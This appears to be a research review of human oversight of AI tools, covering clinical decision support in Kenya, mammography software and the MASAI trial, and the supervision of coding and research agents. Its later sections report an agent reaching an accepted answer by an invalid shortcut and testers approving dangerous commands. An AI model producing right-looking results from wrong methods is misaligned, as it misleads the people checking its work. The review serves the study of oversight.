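Studies of language models suggest that fitting a general tool into a job takes continual effort. *Configuration Work* (2025) followed four groups of eight workers through a seven-month programme and uses its title as the term for what they did to make the models useful. *Context Collapse* (2026) is based on interviews with 15 professionals in fields such as medicine, law and chip design. What the tools treated as context often did not match the situation in which these people worked, which left them with extra work.

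*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence that users check models' answers than the studies of data scientists do. Its participants said they looked up answers elsewhere, and one compared several models' answers to the same question. Many stopped using a model for some tasks but kept it for others. The tool saved them time only if prompting it and checking and repairing its output took less effort in total than their old way of working.

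Some people therefore adjust how they use a tool according to how much effort checking takes. But they were describing their own habits, and may have been less careful than they remember. They could also stop using a tool that needed too much checking, which a reviewer often can't do when an employer has assigned the system.

The same people may check a model's output less in a team than when working alone. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), a study of 96 students, 33.2% of reports on individual assignments mentioned testing the model's output, compared with 13.8% on team assignments. Checking remained less common even in team projects with similar technical demands. Students may have assumed that a teammate would check the output, which could also happen in an office where several people approve the same output.

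### Advice in an eleven-minute consultation

Penda Health's clinics in Kenya provide an unusually full record of a language-model tool in daily use. Most of their patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks an officer's work by commenting on the notes, diagnosis and treatment plan, but the officer must still decide whether its advice is right.

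In the first version of the tool, officers had to click a button for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Penda had added a one-paragraph summary because officers found the full advice too long for a busy clinic. They chose the summary in 61% of requests and the full version in 15%. They used the tool partly to confirm diagnoses and often skipped it when a case seemed familiar, so an error that an officer felt sure about would go unchecked.

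Officers rated about a third of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but officers often did not act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had requested the full advice. The officers changed nothing in response in 62% of these visits. The physicians considered the advice harmful in 115 visits. The officers appeared to adopt it fully in 25 of these, partly in 42, and not at all in 48, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

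Officers therefore avoided about 42% of the harmful advice. This figure approximates a detection rate in real work, which few studies provide, but as with the Allegheny overrides, it doesn't show that anyone noticed the errors. The tool reduced the risk in only 118 of the 666 visits where the physicians saw a danger in the officer's original notes. The contrast between these results and the ratings supports Buçinca and colleagues' warning about stated preferences, though most ratings probably concerned the summaries, which the safety study didn't examine.

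Time pressure affected the design of the tool as well as its use. Penda chose GPT-4o for the second version partly because it answered quickly. Models that reasoned for longer could handle difficult questions better, but officers needed the advice before they moved on.

### Whether a better design answers the objection

Tool builders can reply that misuse is evidence against a particular design, not against the idea that experts can correct a model. Several of these studies support that reply. People read InterpretML's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and the food examples helped people reject more errors than the ingredient lists did. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a change of procedure in Thailand that had eye specialists review unreadable pictures alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral, which spared some patients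 an unnecessary journey.

The second version of Penda's tool is the best example of a redesign. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers had often ignored correct advice from the first version. The new version ran automatically whenever an officer finished an important part of the record. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer could open, and red for a serious problem the officer had to acknowledge. Penda had considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda also had to reduce the number of red alerts, because officers start to ignore them if there are too many.

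Across 39,849 visits, officers with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. The difference grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use the tool. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran the study. Independent physicians judged the errors from written records, so better note-taking could account for part of the improvement.

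Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results from a randomised trial of an almost identical tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

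Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Showing people a warning at the right moment evidently doesn't ensure they will respond well. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it can't show how much more Penda's earlier encouragement might have achieved.

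The builders are right that a bad result with one design doesn't show that expert correction fails in general. But an employer has to rely on a specific design, used by its own staff at their working pace, and can't count on a redesign until somebody has tested it in that workplace. Supporters who blame a failure on the design should predict what share of errors reviewers will catch with the new one, then measure that share after several months of ordinary work.

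## Breast screening, where laboratory and clinic can be compared

An employer can measure how well reviewers do after months of ordinary work only if it later learns which cases they got wrong. Breast screening is one of the few fields where this is possible. Radiologists examine X-rays of apparently healthy women and decide whom to recall for more tests, and biopsies and cancer registries later show who had cancer. Radiologists are also tested on selected past cases, so researchers can compare how the same radiologists perform in both settings, sometimes on the same images. Many have worked for years with software that marks suspicious areas.

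### The same radiologists in two settings

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035), and they differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). The laboratory results alone would therefore have understated their accuracy and consistency at work.

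Five years later, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found signs of the opposite. For each of ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales, they gathered 200 examinations that the reader had reported in the previous five years. Five readers reread their sets twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory with similar equipment, with the women's earlier mammograms available both times. The other five reread their sets in the laboratory without the earlier images.

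Soh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. *W* between the original reports and the rereadings was 0.72 at the workplace, 0.73 in the laboratory, and 0.69 in the laboratory without earlier images. When another five readers read one set twice under identical conditions, *W* was still only 0.77.

Two unrelated readings would give a *W* of about 0.5, so these figures show less agreement than they seem to. On an ordinary correlation scale, where unrelated readings score zero, 0.72 is about 0.44 and the baseline of 0.77 is about 0.54. Readers repeated their own judgments only moderately well even when nothing had changed, and this inconsistency probably explains most of the disagreement between test and clinic.

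The location itself made almost no difference to performance. In *Radiologist Self-training*, 335 Australian radiologists took similar tests at workshops or in their own clinics, and the two groups also did about equally well overall.

Sensitivity tended to be higher in the tests than in the clinic, though not significantly so in statistical terms, and specificity changed little. Soh and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the 2008 one because of the information available to the radiologists. The nine American radiologists had used computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In another American study, radiologists had ultrasound and magnified views only in the clinic. If Soh and colleagues are right, those studies partly measured the effect of losing information that radiologists normally have.

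The choice of cases could also affect the comparison. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed but other readers had found. This sets the reader's clinical sensitivity at 50%, far below its usual level, since half of the readers had not missed ten such cancers in five years. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of catching any of these 20 cancers on any given day. On a second reading, the reader will catch about 16, and sensitivity will seem to rise from 50% to 80% without any change in skill or setting. If most of the cancers had been ones the reader caught in the clinic, the comparison would have favoured the clinic in the same way.

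Cancers are also rarer in the clinic than in the test, and Evans and colleagues found that this makes people more likely to miss them when they added extra cancers to a hospital's screening service. Under Australian standards, readers should recall no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones, which could make them more reluctant to recall women at work. But if readers were more reluctant at work, they should have raised more false alarms in the test, and Soh and colleagues did not find that they did.

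An employer therefore can't correct laboratory results by lowering them by a fixed amount. The results can be too high or too low, depending on which information the laboratory removes, how researchers choose the cases and how common the targets are.

### Whether a test picks out the best readers

A test could still help an employer choose reviewers if people who did well on it also did well at work. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues checked this with 83 American radiologists in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (2017). Each radiologist read a set of about 110 mammograms, and 48 of them read a second set two years later. The researchers then compared the results with the radiologists' screening records.

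Readers' ranking on the test sets hardly predicted their ranking in the clinic. The correlation between the two was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was distinguishable from zero. It was higher for sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see (0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity), and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. Obvious cancers don't separate good readers from poor ones because nearly every reader finds them.

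Chance must be part of the reason the measured link between test and clinical performance is weak. The radiologists whose sensitivity the researchers could estimate had each read an average of 26 mammograms from women with cancer over three years, so the clinical figure for a typical radiologist could easily be 13 percentage points too high or too low. The true link is probably stronger, but an employer who has to rely on a single test faces the same noise.

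The radiologists' average sensitivity was 87% in the clinic and 69% in the test, but these figures aren't directly comparable, because the test included harder cases and the 69% also counts healthy women whom a panel of experts would have recalled. Miglioretti and colleagues looked up the original clinical readings of the test images, mostly by other radiologists. Those readings had caught 73–83% of the cancers, depending on the set, and radiologists in the tests caught 72–83%, so the gap in sensitivity disappeared when the images and the definition of a miss were the same.

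### Computer-aided detection after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after favourable studies on test sets. The software marks areas that might be cancer, but a correct mark helps a patient only if the radiologist decides to act on it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the early studies measured how well the software marked cancers on selected mammograms.

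The software spread more because of payment than because of evidence. In 2001, American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Lehman and colleagues explain why software that marks cancers well might not help much in practice. On the most optimistic view, it would let radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, they would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. In a test set with many cancers, a far larger share of the marks would be right.

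Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three American states installed the software. Afterwards, their radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

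Lehman and colleagues studied more cancers and used newer, digital images. They analysed 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Radiologists used the software for 495,818 of the examinations. Five regional registries linked the examinations to cancer records, and a cancer counted as missed if it was diagnosed within a year of a clear result and before the next screening.

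Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way, but found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, with the software (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000). Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

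To check whether the radiologists who used the software were simply less skilled, Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it. They caught 83.3% of cancers with the software (odds of about 5 to 1) and 89.6% without it (nearly 9 to 1). After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

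The comparison may be confounded, because nobody had assigned women to the software at random. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have used it more for difficult mammograms. The groups also differed in race and screening history. About 83% of examinations with the software were of white women, compared with 49% of those without it, and 73% of examinations with the software followed a mammogram from the previous year, compared with 58% of those without it. Screening history matters because cancers tend to be harder to catch when the last mammogram was recent. In the data from the three states, radiologists caught 77% of cancers when the last mammogram was 9–15 months old and 88% when it was 21–27 months old.

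Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this gap and for age and race, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without the software removes differences in skill between radiologists, but many worked with the software at one site and without it at another, where the patients may have differed. The radiologists in this comparison also read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this part of the analysis.

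The evidence against a large benefit is much stronger than the evidence of harm. The margin of error for the software's effect on the odds of finding a cancer ran from a 16% decrease to a 15% increase, which excludes the 20% gain its supporters had hoped for.

A laboratory study had pointed to one way the software could do harm. Lehman and colleagues cite work by Taplin and others in which radiologists were less likely to report some visible lesions when the software had not marked them. Laboratory evidence was useful here when it tested the radiologist and the software together, as this study did. The early favourable studies had measured only the software's marks.

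These findings also make Soh and colleagues' explanation of the 2008 result less plausible. If computer-aided detection didn't make radiologists more accurate in practice, taking it away in the laboratory is unlikely to have made those nine much worse.

### The MASAI trial

Current AI is much better at reading mammograms than the software of the 2000s, but it too has looked better in laboratories than in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, cites a review that compared how often AI and radiologists scored a mammogram with cancer higher than one without, which is a measure of accuracy. In laboratory reader studies of ordinary mammograms, AI did so 87% of the time and radiologists 81%. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of screening mammograms, the two did about equally well.

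A randomised trial avoids most of the problems with the American data. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), Swedish researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

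The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper published in July 2026.

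| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The researchers had planned to accept AI-supported reading if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher than the old method's. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. The trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers, because the difference between about 82 cases with AI-supported reading and 93 with the old method could be chance.

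The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear later. If the AI group had had the control group's detection rate and its own interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 76%. Most of the rise to 80.5% therefore came from about 74 additional cancers found at screening.

Some of the additional cancers might never have caused illness. The position paper is more favourable, because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening should help to settle this, since fewer cancers should turn up later in the AI-supported group if the AI helped radiologists find them sooner. In Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Kristina Lång, one of the trial's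 researchers, calls for such follow-up and for studies of cost.

MASAI provides good evidence that having one radiologist and an AI read most mammograms is about as safe as having two radiologists read them all, but it doesn't show which part of the arrangement was responsible for the result. Gommers (2026) mentions in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, that only experienced radiologists read the examinations assigned to a single reader. Radiologists also had a separate list of high-scoring examinations, among which cancers were much more common, and this alone could have made them more alert. The marks on the images may have contributed a lot or very little.

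The older software typically left the division of work as it was and gave radiologists more marks to consider. Transpara is also far more accurate than that software, and no trial has separated the effect of its accuracy from the effect of dividing the work differently. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that employers should redesign the work instead of adding a tool to it.

### Cancers that the AI scores too low

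MASAI also doesn't show how often radiologists catch the AI's errors, because its totals combine the cancers the AI scored too low with the many it scored correctly.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, roughly indicates how many cancers the AI scores too low. Version 1.7 of Transpara, the one MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rules, the other 12.9% would have gone to a single radiologist with a lower score. The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether that radiologist would still have found them.

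In an experiment in Gommers's thesis, nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, once without AI and twice with it. In one session with AI, they saw its overall rating immediately but had to click to see the areas it had marked. In the other, they saw both immediately. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong.

| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks shown at once |
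|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught among those the AI left unmarked | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Healthy women cleared among those the AI marked | 60% | 57% | 57% |

The two right-hand figures in the first row are detection rates for cancers the AI missed, which hardly any other screening study provides. Both are very low. The percentages imply that the AI missed only nine cancers, so the nine radiologists made 81 readings of them. They caught the cancer in 22 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks shown at once. These differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant, but a broader measure, based on the radiologists' ratings of how likely cancer was, fell significantly with both kinds of AI support.

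The mammograms that the AI marked wrongly evidently tended to mislead radiologists too, even when they read without AI. When they rated one of the unmarked cancers and one of the wrongly marked healthy cases, they rated the cancer higher only 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The AI's help considerably improved the radiologists' accuracy on cases the AI got right. Such cases would be far more common in ordinary screening than in this experiment, so the AI could make radiologists more accurate overall while making them worse at catching its errors. That would be consistent with MASAI's results, but the experiment is too small and artificial to show that it happened there.

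Researchers can measure what each reader contributes by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design lets researchers count the cancers that only the AI found and those that only people found. According to Gommers's thesis, the AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

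But radiologists who can't see the AI's output aren't overseeing it. To measure oversight, researchers could hide the AI's initial reading in a random share of cases and compare how often radiologists caught cancers the AI had missed when they could and couldn't see its reading. Such a trial would have to be very large, because few screened women have breast cancer and the AI misses only a small fraction of those cancers.

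### Why breast screening can be measured

Missed breast cancers usually come to light, so researchers could discover that computer-aided detection had fallen short of expectations. A woman with a growing tumour will probably see a doctor within a few years, and a registry records the diagnosis even if she goes to another hospital. Unless its screening records were linked to the registry, the first hospital would count her as correctly cleared. Miglioretti and colleagues point out that most American facilities can't link these records themselves, so even in breast screening most radiologists don't know their own sensitivity.

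No registry could do the same for refused loans or rejected job applications. The doctor who reads head scans is in a better position because a hospital could trace patients who came back with a bleed, but it would also need records from other hospitals.

Even in breast screening, outcomes don't always show who made a mistake. Some interval cancers grow after the screening or are invisible on the mammogram. Gommers's thesis cites reviews in which experts re-examined the earlier images and judged that radiologists had missed between 14% and 35% of interval cancers. A radiologist can therefore have low sensitivity despite missing few cancers that anyone could have seen.

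Researchers would also have needed about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software, to measure reliably how computer-aided detection affects sensitivity. MASAI's interim analysis covered 80,033 women, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even the difference in cancers found was not yet statistically significant (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, P = 0.052). National screening programmes can supply samples this large, but a single hospital or company usually can't.

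Researchers can also compare results across years and countries because the task has stayed much the same. Radiologists still look at standard views of each breast and decide whether to recall the woman. The software changes much faster. Lehman and colleagues published their results 17 years after the first approval. MASAI took less than five years from its first participant to its final results, but a newer version of Transpara was available by then. In the Norwegian data, that version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so only about half as many would have been left to a single radiologist. MASAI's results don't show how well radiologists would catch those that remain.

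## Whether findings about single outputs hold for AI agents

Radiologists in a screening programme judge finished images, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at its work. If the tool for head scans were an agent, it might search the patient's records, choose an earlier scan for comparison, order a blood test and write the report. The doctor could agree with the report and still miss a mistake the agent made in an earlier step.

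Much of the research on supervising agents concerns software development, where many professionals already use them. Programmers have an advantage over most reviewers because they can run an agent's code to see whether it works.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut when they went through the agent's steps.

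A study that scored only answers would have recorded no error here, yet the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with other flies. Before anyone can calculate a detection rate for agents, they have to decide whether a correct result from an unacceptable method counts as an error. Scientists would say it does, because other people rely on the method, but someone who asked an agent to find a cheap flight might not care.

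Other faulty steps change the result without any visible sign of error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the chart looks plausible.

Reviewing an agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain its reasoning is quicker, but Passi and Singh say such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

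Reviewers who wait for a visible sign of trouble may also be too late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the first visible sign of failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so an attentive person might have caught some of these errors. But returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the agent would have repeated a faulty plan. These figures are rough because an AI model did the tracing, and they don't show how often agents go wrong because the study included only failed runs.

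Small error rates also add up over a run. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever happened before. The chance that a run of 100 actions contains at least one wrong action is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions, each action has a 0.2% chance of being wrong and going unnoticed. The chance that the run contains at least one such action is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

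An employer who had read that reviewers catch 80% of errors probably wouldn't expect them to miss at least one error in nearly one run in five. Errors in real runs aren't independent, and agents correct some of their own, but the detection rate for single outputs still can't be used as the rate for whole runs.

### Four conditions for supervising an agent

Passi and Singh argue that effective supervision of an agent depends on four conditions. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret its steps as well as its result. *Control* means being able to direct it, for example by restricting its access to data or requiring it to ask permission. *Intervention* means being able to pause, redirect or reverse its work in time.

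Intervention depends on the other conditions, because a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. But in the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers had focused mostly on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

A good display can make observing an agent's work take much less time. When an agent analysed how flies' legs move, the laboratory's lead researcher first looked at a chart of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong early on. The check was quick, but it required knowing how flies walk. It would also miss some errors, such as every label being one frame out, because the lines would still alternate.

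If the researchers gave an agent only the goal, it had to choose a method and might choose a bad one. They could avoid this by spelling out every step, but then they did much of the work themselves.

The laboratory's staff examined runs afterwards and did not watch agents continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence about how people reconstruct a run than about how they stop one. Passi and Singh did not measure whether people catch more errors when all four conditions hold.

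### How experienced developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least once a week. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- control in advance, such as listing files that the agent must never delete
- joint planning, in which developer and agent agree on a design and divide the job into small pieces
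- live monitoring of the agent's actions
- later review of the finished code

The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards, and few did much live monitoring. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they usually waited for the result. Intervening while an agent was working often went badly, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

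The developers found the code hard to review because there was a lot of it and they hadn't written it. Whenever an agent fixed something, it could also change other parts of the code, so they had to reread all of it. One developer still read and approved every line, but others took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming it had followed the plan. They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, though tests cover only what their author thought of. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a programming language or library, which was when they were least able to notice a mistake.

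Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can inspect. That may be true, but interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

The sample is also narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most were heavy users at companies that could afford generous access to agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now often work for hours on larger tasks, which makes waiting for the result riskier. Passi took part in both this study and the laboratory fieldwork, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

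A later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found more live monitoring, with 57% of developers saying they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Longer tasks may have made watching more worthwhile, but developers may also watch less than they say. The developers wanted agents to pause at points where they had seen agents go wrong before, which would not help with unfamiliar failures.

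### Confidence after a missed defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how many of an agent's errors people catch. Their 36 participants, mostly of intermediate ability in Python, each did six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the built-in tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it passed the tests but had a silent defect; for example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. They recorded participants' actions, eye movements and heart rate, and asked them after each task how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked.

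Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. Most of those who missed a defect had checked something:

| Stage reached with a silent defect | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

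Someone could rerun the billing program's example, or ask the agent to check its own code, without testing a refund. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer can't find missed errors by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of that difference must be the time spent fixing it. Eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable signs of a missed defect. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners, but experience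 with agents made no difference.

In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful, and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

But the 1 of 11 (9%) comes from only six people, and it is too low for fading care to explain. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a round's visible failure, so if they had simply stopped being extra careful, they should have returned to about that rate. Task difficulty also varied, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but chance probably explains part of it.

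The change between the two rounds of three tasks is more encouraging. After the first round, participants learned which of their solutions were right, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may also have helped, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback. They also rarely find errors in as many as one task out of three, and they probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

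### Approvals and interruptions in real use

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

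Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make a similar point for Cursor, another developer of coding agents. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they give no figures.

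Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and people protecting their own work might well do better. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in this test, so the 89% is hard to judge.

Users push back more in *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real sessions with coding agents. They interrupted the agent in 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to its response after about 46% of prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the agents' code remained in the final version.

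These corrections did not keep security flaws out of the code. In *SWE-chat*, users objected about as often when they left all the coding to the agent as when they shared it. But code written entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for people coding alone. Users presumably object when they can see that they didn't get what they wanted, but a security weakness is usually invisible until somebody looks for it.

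### Supervising selectively

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people don't need to approve every action, and that they learn when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

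Experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems, which is plausibly a skill. But the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who got poor results from agents may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Users readily reject plans, which suggests that reviewing plans is one good use of human attention. A plan is short, it comes before any action has effects, and the user knows better than the agent what the work is for. But approving a plan gives no protection when the agent departs from it, and the developers in the interviews often assumed that the agent had followed the plan.

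Automated checks can do part of the oversight. In Anthropic's test, the check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers' review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to only 89.6%. People might add more if they saw only the few commands that the check flagged as doubtful. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which assumes that they will look more carefully than the testers did.

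The check also covers only actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It would not stop an agent from using one fly to represent a group or from ignoring refunds, because neither requires a dangerous command. Wang and colleagues judged that independent checks, such as a separate AI that reads the evidence the agents ignored, could have caught most of the failures they studied, but they did not test any such checks.

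### Measuring or declaring a reviewer's success rate

Anyone who sends only some of an agent's work to human reviewers needs to know how well those reviewers handle it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an organisation can rely on an agent and its reviewers together. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems.

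In its simplest form, the agent finishes a case and states its confidence. The organisation accepts the result if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person. Let *c* be the share of cases it accepts, *a* the share of those that the agent got right, and *h* the share of referred cases that the person resolves correctly. Then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

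The organisation sets a target for reliability, looks for the threshold that meets it with the least review, and tests that threshold on new cases. The organisation must either measure *h* or state it as an assumption.

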